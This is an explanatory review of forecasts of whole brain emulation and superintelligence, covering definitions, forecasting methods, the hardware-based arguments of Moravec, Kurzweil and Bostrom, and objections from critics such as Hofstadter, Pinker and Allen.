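# Forecasts of brain emulation and superintelligence: their evidence and methods

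## What is being forecast, and what counts as a mechanism?

Forecasts of brain emulation estimate when a working copy of a human brain will run on a computer, and forecasts of superintelligence estimate when AI will outdo people at nearly all mental work. Computer scientists, futurists and journalists have been predicting when machines will match human intelligence since the 1950s, and their dates vary widely. In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put the emulation of a human brain a few decades away. Some AI forecasters expect machines to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. These two forecasts do not conflict, because they concern different machines. Judging a forecast therefore requires knowing which event it dates and how the forecaster arrived at the date.

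### Three targets

The usual definition of whole brain emulation comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Emulation means scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Because the model copies a particular brain, an emulation of a given person would have that person's memories and habits, and for the same internal reasons.

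A footnote in the roadmap defines simulation and emulation formally. A system has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for an input I, and it produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F and f are the same rule, up to a relabelling of the states. Brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which a tiny initial difference grows until the two systems behave differently, so no model could pass this test for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's error has to be smaller than the noise already present in the brain.

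Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) trained on a person's diary. The model would copy the diarist's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. The same team's web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), sets minimum requirements for an emulation. The model must include nearly all the neurons, take its wiring from an accurate connectome (a map of the neurons and the connections between them), distinguish types of cell, treat each neuron as at least a simple spiking unit, and run in time steps fine enough to capture single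 spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal. A model that meets these requirements is only a candidate, and its faithfulness still has to be measured.

A brain simulation, as most neuroscientists use the term, is easier to build than an emulation. It is a computer model of brain-like tissue that need not copy anybody's brain or do anything that a brain does. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation the size of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and used MRI scans to decide how many neurons to put in each, which works out at close to 900,000 for a block of cortex. A second type of scan, which detects the direction of nerve fibres, set the odds that a neuron in one block connects to a neuron in another. They had no wiring data below that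 level, so the software drew the connections at random. The synapses never change, so the model cannot learn. The software can also save memory by regenerating synapses from a random seed whenever a neuron fires, instead of storing them. This would not work with a scan of a real person, whose synapses cannot be generated from a seed.

The run produced patterns of spikes, in a normal and an epileptic version, but no behaviour. Feng and colleagues reasonably offer the simulation as a tool for studying brain disorders. It has as many neurons as a complete human brain, so a forecaster who had promised "a simulation of the human brain" by 2026 could claim to have been right. However, it does not meet the connectome requirement in the minimum standard set by Zanichelli and colleagues.

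The third target, superintelligence, involves human brains only as a standard of comparison. Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in nearly every field, from science to dealing with other people. The definition leaves the design open, so a digital computer or cultured brain tissue could qualify. Many forecasters predict the date of an earlier milestone, AGI, meaning AI that matches skilled people across nearly all mental work, though they differ over exactly what it must match.

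AI has made great progress without copying a brain. For example, on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unproven since 1859. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, and independent mathematicians confirmed it by computer the next day, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. According to Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), some people wonder whether the proof is the beginning of superintelligence. Under Bostrom's definition, the proof counts towards only one of many fields.

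The only safe inference from one target to another is that whoever emulates a whole human brain has also run a simulation with that many neurons. An emulation of an ordinary person would have an ordinary person's abilities, perhaps at a higher speed. Thousands of fast copies working together might amount to a superintelligence, but that claim needs its own argument. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* therefore treats whether emulation will arrive before or after superintelligence as an open question, with a separate date for each.

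### Reading a dated forecast

Careful forecasters give a spread of years. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of some event at 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2080. The median is 2040, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen by then as to happen later or never. Newspapers tend to report this as "experts predict 2040", which omits the spread, the most informative part. Here the spread extends ten years before the median and forty years after it, a common shape because progress can stall for much longer than it can run ahead.

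If 2030 passes without the predicted event, the forecaster has not been refuted, having given that outcome a 90% chance, but the forecast should still change. Once the 10% chance of the event happening by 2030 is ruled out, the new median is the year at which the old curve reached 55%, somewhat after 2040.

A conditional median is the year by which an event is 50% likely, given that it happens at all or that some other stated condition holds. Suppose the condition has probability p and, if it holds, the event has probability F(t) of happening by year t. If the event can happen only when the condition holds, its unconditional probability by year t is p × F(t). With p at 80% and a conditional median of 2040, the unconditional probability by 2040 is 40%, and the unconditional median falls later, when F reaches 62.5%. If p is below 50%, there is no unconditional median, because the probability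 never reaches 50%. Two forecasters can therefore agree on every conditional date and still disagree widely about whether the event will happen.

Comparisons between forecasts often reduce all this to a single year. When Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, Armstrong used the 50% year where a predictor gave one and the midpoint where a predictor gave only a range. If a predictor had dated only superintelligence, or only some partial AI, he used that date unchanged. These rules are sensible enough, but they would record the imaginary forecast above as 2055, fifteen years after its median, if it had given only its range.

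### Six ways of reaching a date

Armstrong and Sotala also sorted predictions by method, using six categories that are still useful: causal models, non-causal models, the outside view, philosophical arguments, expert authority and non-expert authority.

A causal model starts from facts about the present and derives what they lead to, so different facts would give a different result, and a reader who doubts the result can dispute a specific number. For example, a mouse brain has a volume of about 450 cubic millimetres. If one microscope could image a cubic millimetre a month (an invented rate), fifty microscopes would need nine months to image the whole brain, and a hundred would need half as long. A human brain has a volume of more than a million cubic millimetres, so fifty microscopes would need about two thousand years.

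A non-causal model extrapolates a measured trend without explaining what drives it. Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year, and he later revised the period to two years. Forecasters use the name loosely; Bostrom stated the law as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months. Growth of this kind multiplies a quantity by 2^(t/D) over t years, where D is the doubling time. If a computer to match the brain had to be a thousand times faster than today's, that would take about ten doublings, or fifteen years at Bostrom's rate and twenty at the slower one. If the estimate of the brain's needs is wrong by a factor of ten, the date shifts by about five years at Bostrom's rate. Such forecasts look robust because even a large error about the brain changes the date little, provided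 that the trend continues and that lack of speed was the obstacle.

The curve itself doesn't establish either proviso. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out that when an expert uses Moore's law to predict a date for AI, we still have to trust the expert's judgement that a given level of computing power will yield AI. To assess whether a curve will continue, they suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would have survived. Moore's law does well on this test because it needs little more than a surviving technological civilisation and, arguably, a free market. The economist Robin Hanson's model does badly because it dates the next technological revolution from the spacing of earlier ones, such as farming and industry, and Europe might have industrialised at quite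 a different time without its coal. The test helps show what a model assumes, though it cannot prove the model wrong.

To take the outside view is to put a case in a class of similar cases and expect it to turn out as they did. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, noted that many measures of computing grow exponentially, counted AI among them and concluded that AI would do the same. The forecast depends on the choice of class. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the same method but reached the opposite conclusion, because he grouped AI research with its own history of early success, lofty claims and disappointment. Armstrong and colleagues justifiably complain that people who argue this way rarely defend their choice of class.

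Philosophical arguments usually aim to show that AI is impossible, or that it must first overcome a particular obstacle, and they seldom give a date. The remaining methods rely on the speaker's authority. An expert's judgement may fill gaps where nobody yet has an argument, and in a young field it may be the best method available. In Armstrong and Sotala's view, a famous physicist or chief executive has no such authority on AI, so their predictions should be judged by the reasons they give. Most published forecasts mix several methods, so it helps to identify the step that most affects the conclusion, which is often a judgement used to connect two credible-looking numbers.

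### Steady work and new ideas

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which is progress that comes from hard work and money, from "insight", which is progress that depends on an idea nobody has had yet. People forecast grind fairly well. Video games, for example, come out late but seldom absurdly late, even though making one takes considerable invention. Insight is harder to forecast, especially in AI, where nobody can list the missing ideas or be sure that any are missing. Armstrong and colleagues later added that the distinction is one of degree.

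A forecast based on grind estimates when the known work will be finished. The event also cannot happen until the last necessary idea is found, so this date is only the earliest possible one. A forecaster may call it the expected date only after showing that the work needs no new idea. Armstrong and Sotala found that many predictions of the "Moore's law, hence AI" type omit this step.

They thought the case for brain emulation was much better, which is understandable. Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that someone could copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought, as long as they knew its parts, the connections and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. If that is right, emulation is mostly a very large job of measurement. But seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring a neuron's function from its structure an unsolved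 challenge, and they report that nobody knows which biological details a faithful copy requires. More measurement may settle both points, but a new insight may also be needed, and a forecast date that assumes it isn't is to that extent a guess.

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution no one could sensibly date, and its proof surprised even people who had closely followed AI's progress in mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it around 2035. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) calls the proof a huge surprise, even though OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on open mathematical problems the month before.

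The way the proof was produced complicates the distinction, however. Häggström says it came from patiently prompting an unreleased model. If developers can get ideas by running machines for longer, some work that used to require insight becomes routine, and dates that once looked hopeless to estimate may start to follow a trend. Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to anything with a definite test, including improving AI. Brain emulation would presumably gain less, or gain later, because finding out which details of a neuron matter takes experiments on living animals as well as proofs and programs.

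Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed from the computer scientist Nick Szabo the rule that a proposal for a technology that exists only on paper should list its uncertainties and experiments that would reduce them. Similarly, a forecast should state the causal links between present conditions and the event, which inputs have been measured and which are guesses, and what early observation would count against it. In the microscope example, the brain's volume has been measured, but the imaging rate is a guess. Using the finished images to date emulation would also require assuming that a map of the wiring is enough to work out how the neurons behave. Researchers can test that assumption now in fruit flies, because they already have the fly's complete connectome. If models built on it kept failing to act like flies, that would be evidence against the forecast long before anyone had imaged a mouse brain.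 A trend on its own doesn't identify causes, and the only early sign that it is failing is a bend in the curve. If a forecast rests only on expert judgement, there may be no sign that it is wrong until the date has passed.

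## What did Moravec, Kurzweil and other futurists base their dates on?

The best-known early dates for human-level machines come from an argument about hardware. A forecaster estimates how many operations per second would match a human brain, extrapolates the falling price of computing to find when a machine that fast will be affordable, and assumes that intelligence will follow soon afterwards. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the argument from the 1970s onwards, and Ray Kurzweil made it famous. Anyone can check the arithmetic behind the brain estimate and the price curve, but the forecasters had much less evidence for the assumption that intelligence would follow.

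### From the retina to the whole brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and roboticists had already written vision programs that do a similar job. The retina handles roughly ten images a second and sends its output along about a million nerve fibres, each of which signals edges or movement in one small patch of the image. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain, or 100 million MIPS.

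Moravec's estimate depends heavily on scaling from the retina to the brain by volume. He put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neuron count would have given 10^12. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that he did scale by neuron count for his 1988 book *Mind Children*, evidently with a larger ratio, and got 10^13. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This is a sensible reason, but he gives no evidence that a larger neuron does proportionally more computing.

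Moravec offered two checks on his estimate that the brain is worth 100 million MIPS, and both are weak. The first assumes that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte. The brain would then hold 100 million megabytes, which fits the usual ratio in computers of one megabyte per MIPS, but the one byte is a guess. The second uses Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was worth about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no separate measurement of that fraction. An estimate ten times higher would have fit equally well if he had assumed a three-hundredth instead.

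The figure of 10^14 instructions per second is also for a machine running efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together, not for an emulation. It allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. Such a machine might have human abilities without being a copy of any particular person.

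### What people would pay for a brain

Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the human brain in computing power, and that their successors ten years later would be more than powerful enough to match it. He still didn't expect human-like machines by 2008, because he thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. Human-like machines would make economic sense, he argued, only when the hardware cost about $1,000.

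Moravec estimated the date from the price trend. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every eighteen months in the 1980s and about every twelve months in the late 1990s. In 1998, individual AI programs had about 500 MIPS to work with and needed 200,000 times more, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Counting from 1998, they would reach that level in about 2016 if capacity doubled every year, 2024 if it doubled every eighteen months and 2033 if it doubled every two years. Moravec himself predicted the 2020s.

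Moravec's dates moved later mostly because he changed his judgement of what people would pay. In 1974, with a brain estimate of 10^12, he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could connect a million cheap chips in about ten years for a few billion dollars. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an article from the late 1970s, he still held that engineers could close a millionfold gap within ten years. When no such project appeared, he began to think of a supercomputer in about twenty years, and in *Mind Children* of a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030. Going from a few billion dollars to $1,000 takes about 21 doublings, or more than thirty years at eighteen months each, while the hundredfold rise in his brain estimate over the same period adds only ten years.

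In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom estimated when supercomputers, rather than cheap machines, would match the brain's computing power, so his dates are earlier. He took Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as a lower bound. For the upper bound, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second per synapse and about 5 bits per signal. This gives 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations per second. The fastest computer in December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10^12. Assuming that computing power doubled every twelve to eighteen months, Bostrom got 2004 to 2008 for the lower bound and 2015 to 2024 for the upper, although the upper-bound dates fit the unrounded figure. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get such machines.

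Hardware reached the lower bound on schedule. In a postscript from October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, but he noted no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge also based his dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware, without a calculation of his own. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "singularity" for the point at which minds greater than human ones drive progress and human models of the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware.

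Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. Closing that gap would take fifty years if computing power doubled every eighteen months. Vinge thought that if the second minority was right, the singularity might never happen, because engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips and hardware performance would level off.

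### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argued that the curve would not level off because people use each generation of technology to build the next, which speeds up further progress, and because they spend more on developing computers as computers become more cost-effective. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) called this a law and applied it to evolution as well as technology. He accepted that any one technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, but he argued that inventors then move to a new one. Computing had already moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional circuits next.

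His mathematical model has two main quantities, the computing power V that a dollar buys and the stock of knowledge W about building computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give dW/dt = kW, whose solution is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, and knowledge grows in proportion to spending times V, the growth rate itself increases exponentially. Kurzweil had plotted 49 machines from the twentieth century and found such an acceleration: computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. His fitted curve was:

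calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The fitted curve reaches that level late in 2023, in line with his published date of "around the year 2023", and reaches the capacity of ten billion brains in 2049, also as he stated. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, gave 2020 as the date when computers would exceed the brain's memory and computing ability.

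Kurzweil's model proposes a cause for the trend that someone could investigate. But he didn't measure how much a given increase in knowledge improves computers. He chose the constants to fit historical prices, so his dates come from extrapolation, and he uses the feedback argument to justify the extrapolation.

By 2005, in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil was using separate estimates of the computing power needed to match human abilities and to copy a particular person. He estimated the first by scaling up from working models of small brain regions, as Moravec had. Scaling up from the retina gave 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain. A program that locates sounds needed 10^11 for a task that he assigned to at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10^14. A simulated piece of cerebellum needed about 10^4 operations per second per neuron, or 10^15 for the brain.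 He adopted 10^16 to be cautious.

Kurzweil estimated that "uploading" a person, which amounts to whole brain emulation, would take about 10^19 calculations per second. He started from about 10^16 synaptic events per second and allowed 1,000 calculations for each, to capture the complicated responses within a neuron. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by around 2020, and the software for human-level function to take about ten years longer.

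Kurzweil's most famous date, 2045 for the Singularity, comes from a different threshold. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second and the world would spend $10^12 a year on computing, so each year's new machines would perform 10^35 calculations per second in total. All living human brains together perform about 10^26, assuming ten billion people at 10^16 each. The new machines would have a billion times humanity's computing capacity, which Kurzweil judged profound enough to count as the Singularity. AI Impacts points out that the choice of a billion is hard to justify. By the same calculation, a year's new machines would match all human brains in the early 2030s, and Kurzweil doesn't explain why that would be less disruptive.

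### Why a thousandfold error moves the date so little

At an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that this hardly mattered, because an error of a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by nine years, and a factor of a billion by only twenty-six.

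If computing per dollar doubles every D years, and the brain needs k times more computing than the forecaster assumed, the hardware date becomes D × log2(k) years later.

| Error in the brain estimate | Delay if computing doubles every 18 months | Delay if it doubles every 16 months | Delay according to Kurzweil in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 15 years | 13 years | 9 years |
| 1 million times | 30 years | 27 years | 17 years |
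| 1 billion times | 45 years | 40 years | 26 years |

Kurzweil's delays are shorter because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, but his later data do not show this. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) puts the doubling time at about sixteen months and reports that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing as it had about eighteen years earlier, in 2005. The 2001 curve implies growth of about 220,000 times over the same period. The book also describes the long-run trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means a constant doubling time. The delays that assume steady doubling are therefore safer to rely on.

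Even these delays are short compared with the size of the errors. A slower trend would matter more. If the doubling time lengthened to four years, a thousandfold error would delay the date by forty years. The formula also leaves out software, as Kurzweil accepted in 2001 when he called brain-level hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition". In Edge's *The Singularity*, he says that most observers accept the hardware forecast and that the software is more controversial.

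### From hardware to a mind

When Moravec began making his estimates, his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held the opposite view, that existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec blamed AI's disappointing progress on a lack of computing power. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, roughly enough to match an insect, because researchers had moved from a few very expensive machines to many cheap ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars. In robot vision, a program could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, track a complex patch of grey at 10 MIPS and follow a road at 100 MIPS.

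Moravec expected learning programs to supply the software. A program running at 100 MIPS has so many adjustable settings that learning from examples works better than setting them by hand. Character recognition had already moved from hand-built detectors for parts of letters to programs that learned unusual typefaces. In a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), he added that most human intuition is unconscious, and that earlier researchers had gone wrong by copying only conscious reasoning. He proposed developing robots in stages that parallel the evolution of the brain.

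This was real evidence, but it was limited. Most of the examples were of perception, and Moravec admitted that the data faded out at about 10,000 MIPS, a factor of 10,000 below his figure for the brain. It was also impossible to tell from the examples how much of the progress came from faster machines and how much from better ideas, since researchers had gained both. In the same discussion, Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer. If it did, he suggested, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few people and dismissing the rest.

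Later events support Moravec's argument. Kurzweil recalls visiting Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks (programs loosely modelled on connected neurons), in 1964. Rosenblatt told him that stacking many layers would overcome the weaknesses of his single-layer machine, but Rosenblatt died in 1971 without testing the idea. Networks with many layers succeeded widely only in the 2010s, when a dollar bought about 2.8 billion times as much computing as in 1969, a doubling every eighteen months. In this case a good idea did have to wait for hardware. But nobody in 1971 could have known from the price curve that this idea would work, or how much computing it would need.

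Bostrom drew on evidence from neuroscience. Researchers had rerouted visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains and found that the region became sensitive to visual features. People who went blind early use their visual cortex when they read Braille. Bostrom inferred that the human cortex is largely general-purpose, and that perhaps two or three learning rules, with a suitable starting structure and plenty of sensory input, could reproduce its abilities. If so, programmers would have less to build by hand. But the experiments don't show how long it takes to discover the rules. He called his figure of fifteen years, which led to 2012, "a wild guess". In 2008 he added that he had meant only to outline the case for superintelligence by 2033, which he considered less than 50% likely.

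Vinge gave less support for his forecast. He expected the software to require many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

### The case for exponential brain scanning

Kurzweil's preferred source of software was the brain itself. If researchers could scan it in enough detail, they could work out its methods and build machines that use them, or copy a particular brain. The argument is strongest if one treats scanning as an information technology that improves exponentially, as computing does. When the human genome project began, critics calculated that it would take thousands of years at the sequencing speeds of the time. Sequencing became exponentially faster, and the project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. In 2005 Kurzweil claimed that the spatial and temporal resolution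 of brain-scanning tools was doubling every year, and that databases of brain scans and models were growing about as quickly. At that rate, a database with only a millionth of the necessary information would be complete in twenty years, and a large error about how much detail matters would add only a few more years.

He also thought the task was smaller than it looked. The genome that specifies the brain's initial design contains about a billion bytes, and he estimated that removing the repetition would leave about 100 million. Researchers who wanted only the brain's methods could therefore ignore most individual connections, while copying a person would require all the connections but an understanding of only the local processes. Sandberg and Bostrom later made this last assumption central to their roadmap. Models also seemed to follow soon after data. Lloyd Watts had built a real-time model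 of a large part of the human hearing system that could locate and identify sounds. Researchers in San Diego had connected electronic neurons to living ones from spiny lobsters, and the mixed network behaved like a fully biological one.

The measurements in this argument cover instruments and data. Kurzweil's evidence that data would lead to understanding was a few successes with small or unusually well-studied systems. AI Impacts notes that he never expressed the growth of understanding in years or compared it with the growth of hardware, so his argument cannot show that the software would be ready in time. The genome comparison has the same gap. Sequencing had a defined end, a complete list of letters, which scientists could reach without knowing what most of the letters do.

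In 2001 Kurzweil expected complete maps of all the relevant features of a human brain, and working copies on suitable computers, by the third decade of the century. He argued that destructive scanning of thin slices of frozen brain was already possible in principle and only needed to become faster. His forecast for scanning living brains relied on "nanobots", robots no larger than blood cells that would travel through the capillaries and record each neuron from close by. He predicted that these would arrive around 2030 by extrapolating the falling size of machines and the falling cost of computing. In 2019 he said that collecting everything in his brain would become possible in the 2030s, according to COSM's *Tech Pioneer Ray Kurzweil We Will Merge with Computers by 2045*.

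Kurzweil has not changed his two main dates. By 2029, he expects an AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by conversing in text so well that people cannot tell it from a human. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a broader prediction, in which AI by then will "do everything that any human being can do". He puts the Singularity at 2045, when he expects people to have merged with AI and multiplied their intelligence millions of times. He first gave the 2029 date in 1999 and has kept it even though computing has improved more slowly than his 2001 curve implied. He never derived the ten years he allowed for software from a measured rate, so that allowance can be adjusted for slower computing progress without moving the date.

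## What do cognitive scientists and AI researchers object to?

Most critics of Moravec and Kurzweil accept that computers will get faster, but doubt that this will lead to human-level intelligence by the dates the two men predict. If a critic shows that a forecaster has given no reason to expect machines to match people by, say, 2045, the date is unsupported, but machines might still match people by then. A critic who says they won't is also making a forecast, and needs evidence about how long the remaining work will take.

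### Faster computers and slow understanding

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, thought the forecasters badly underestimated the mind. In an interview with *American Scientist*, quoted in *Have you for example asked Douglas Hofstadter why he isn’t doing everything*, he called the books of Kurzweil and Moravec "an intimate mixture of rubbish and good ideas". He saw no reason in principle why a computer couldn't rival a person. His doubts came from the programs he knew, which were so rigid that a single typing error could ruin them, and he expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years. Rough Type's *Hofstadter on AI* quotes him as "very glad" that AI had so far to go.

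The psychologist Steven Pinker told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that processing power is not "pixie dust", and that the domed cities and jet-packs predicted in his childhood had never arrived. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argued that people gain knowledge by testing explanations against the world, and that a faster computer doesn't speed up those tests. He doesn't think machine minds are impossible, however, and in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015) he endorses Thomas Hobbes's idea that reasoning is a kind of calculation.

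Pinker's jet-pack example takes an outside view, but its reference class is chosen to suit his conclusion. A list of imagined technologies that did arrive, such as video calls and pocket computers, would support the opposite forecast. His argument about testing is better because testing takes time, though it applies mainly to biology and other experimental work.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves gave the most complete version of the objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the steps of their argument. The software for human-level AI could come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045.

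Neuroscientists had barely begun to explain cognition and would have to speed up enormously, but Allen and Greaves expected them to slow down because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more they find that needs explaining. They called this the "complexity brake." In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among neurons. Copying a brain would not avoid the problem, because it requires knowing what the parts do as well as how they connect. AI programs built from scratch were still narrow and brittle. Allen and Greaves expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

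Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*. He argued that software improves exponentially too. His example was a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. He also repeated his argument that the genome is too small to specify much independent detail in the brain, now putting the genome's compressed size at about 50 million bytes. He said that modeling a pancreas requires understanding one cell of each kind, not every cell.

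These replies only partly answer Allen and Greaves. The planning problem was exactly defined before anyone sped up its solution, whereas nobody could write down the problem that a generally intelligent program has to solve. A short genome can also build a brain that takes a very long time to understand, just as a short program can behave in ways no one can predict without running it. But Allen and Greaves had no measured rate for their brake either, so although they had good grounds for saying that Kurzweil's mechanism was missing, their grounds for ruling out 2045 were much weaker.

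AI then advanced through scaling, which neither side had emphasised. Developers trained ever larger neural networks on more data with more computing power. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reports that an international expert panel credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI over the past five years. Developers made these advances even though nobody had a full theory of cognition. The essayist Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, writes of Moravec's "vindication".

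This seriously weakens the claim that human-level AI must wait for a science of the mind. The complexity brake still applies to brain emulation, because more computing power doesn't reveal what a synapse does. Past scaling also doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue. The panel also reports that scaling is running into limits of data and computing power, so developers now focus more on the computing a model uses while it reasons. Ignorance of how intelligence works isn't a reason to favour late dates in particular. Yudkowsky also rejects forecasts based on the brain's computing power, but he thinks they put AI too late.

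Hofstadter has changed his mind, saying in a 2023 podcast excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* that AI systems might very soon be far more intelligent than people, and that this terrified him. Language models surprised him because signals pass through their networks in only one direction, and he would never have expected deep thinking without loops. Commenters on the transcript pointed out that the models do have a kind of loop, because they take in each word they produce before choosing the next.

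Two years later, in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (Horgan, 2025), Hofstadter called the singularity "very possible". In about 1993 he had written an essay, "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether humanity's artificial successors would count as "us". A few years later he changed the year in the title to 2093, and in the interview he wondered about 2033. He has made the date 460 years earlier without a new method for estimating it. He told Horgan that he couldn't give a time frame, and in 2023 he had said that part of him thought five years, part of him twenty, and part of him had no idea. His original estimate of centuries came from an intuition about rigid programs, and he lost that basis once programs became fluent.

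### From one task to all of them

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot-vacuum company iRobot, thinks people misread AI's successes. In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), he distinguishes performance on a task from broader competence. A person who can tell you that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee can also tell you whether Frisbees are edible and whether a three-month-old can play. People assume the same of a program that labels photographs, but in 2017 such a program could only label photographs. Words like "learning" make this mistake easier, because people who hear that a machine has learned Go imagine it learning the way a person would.

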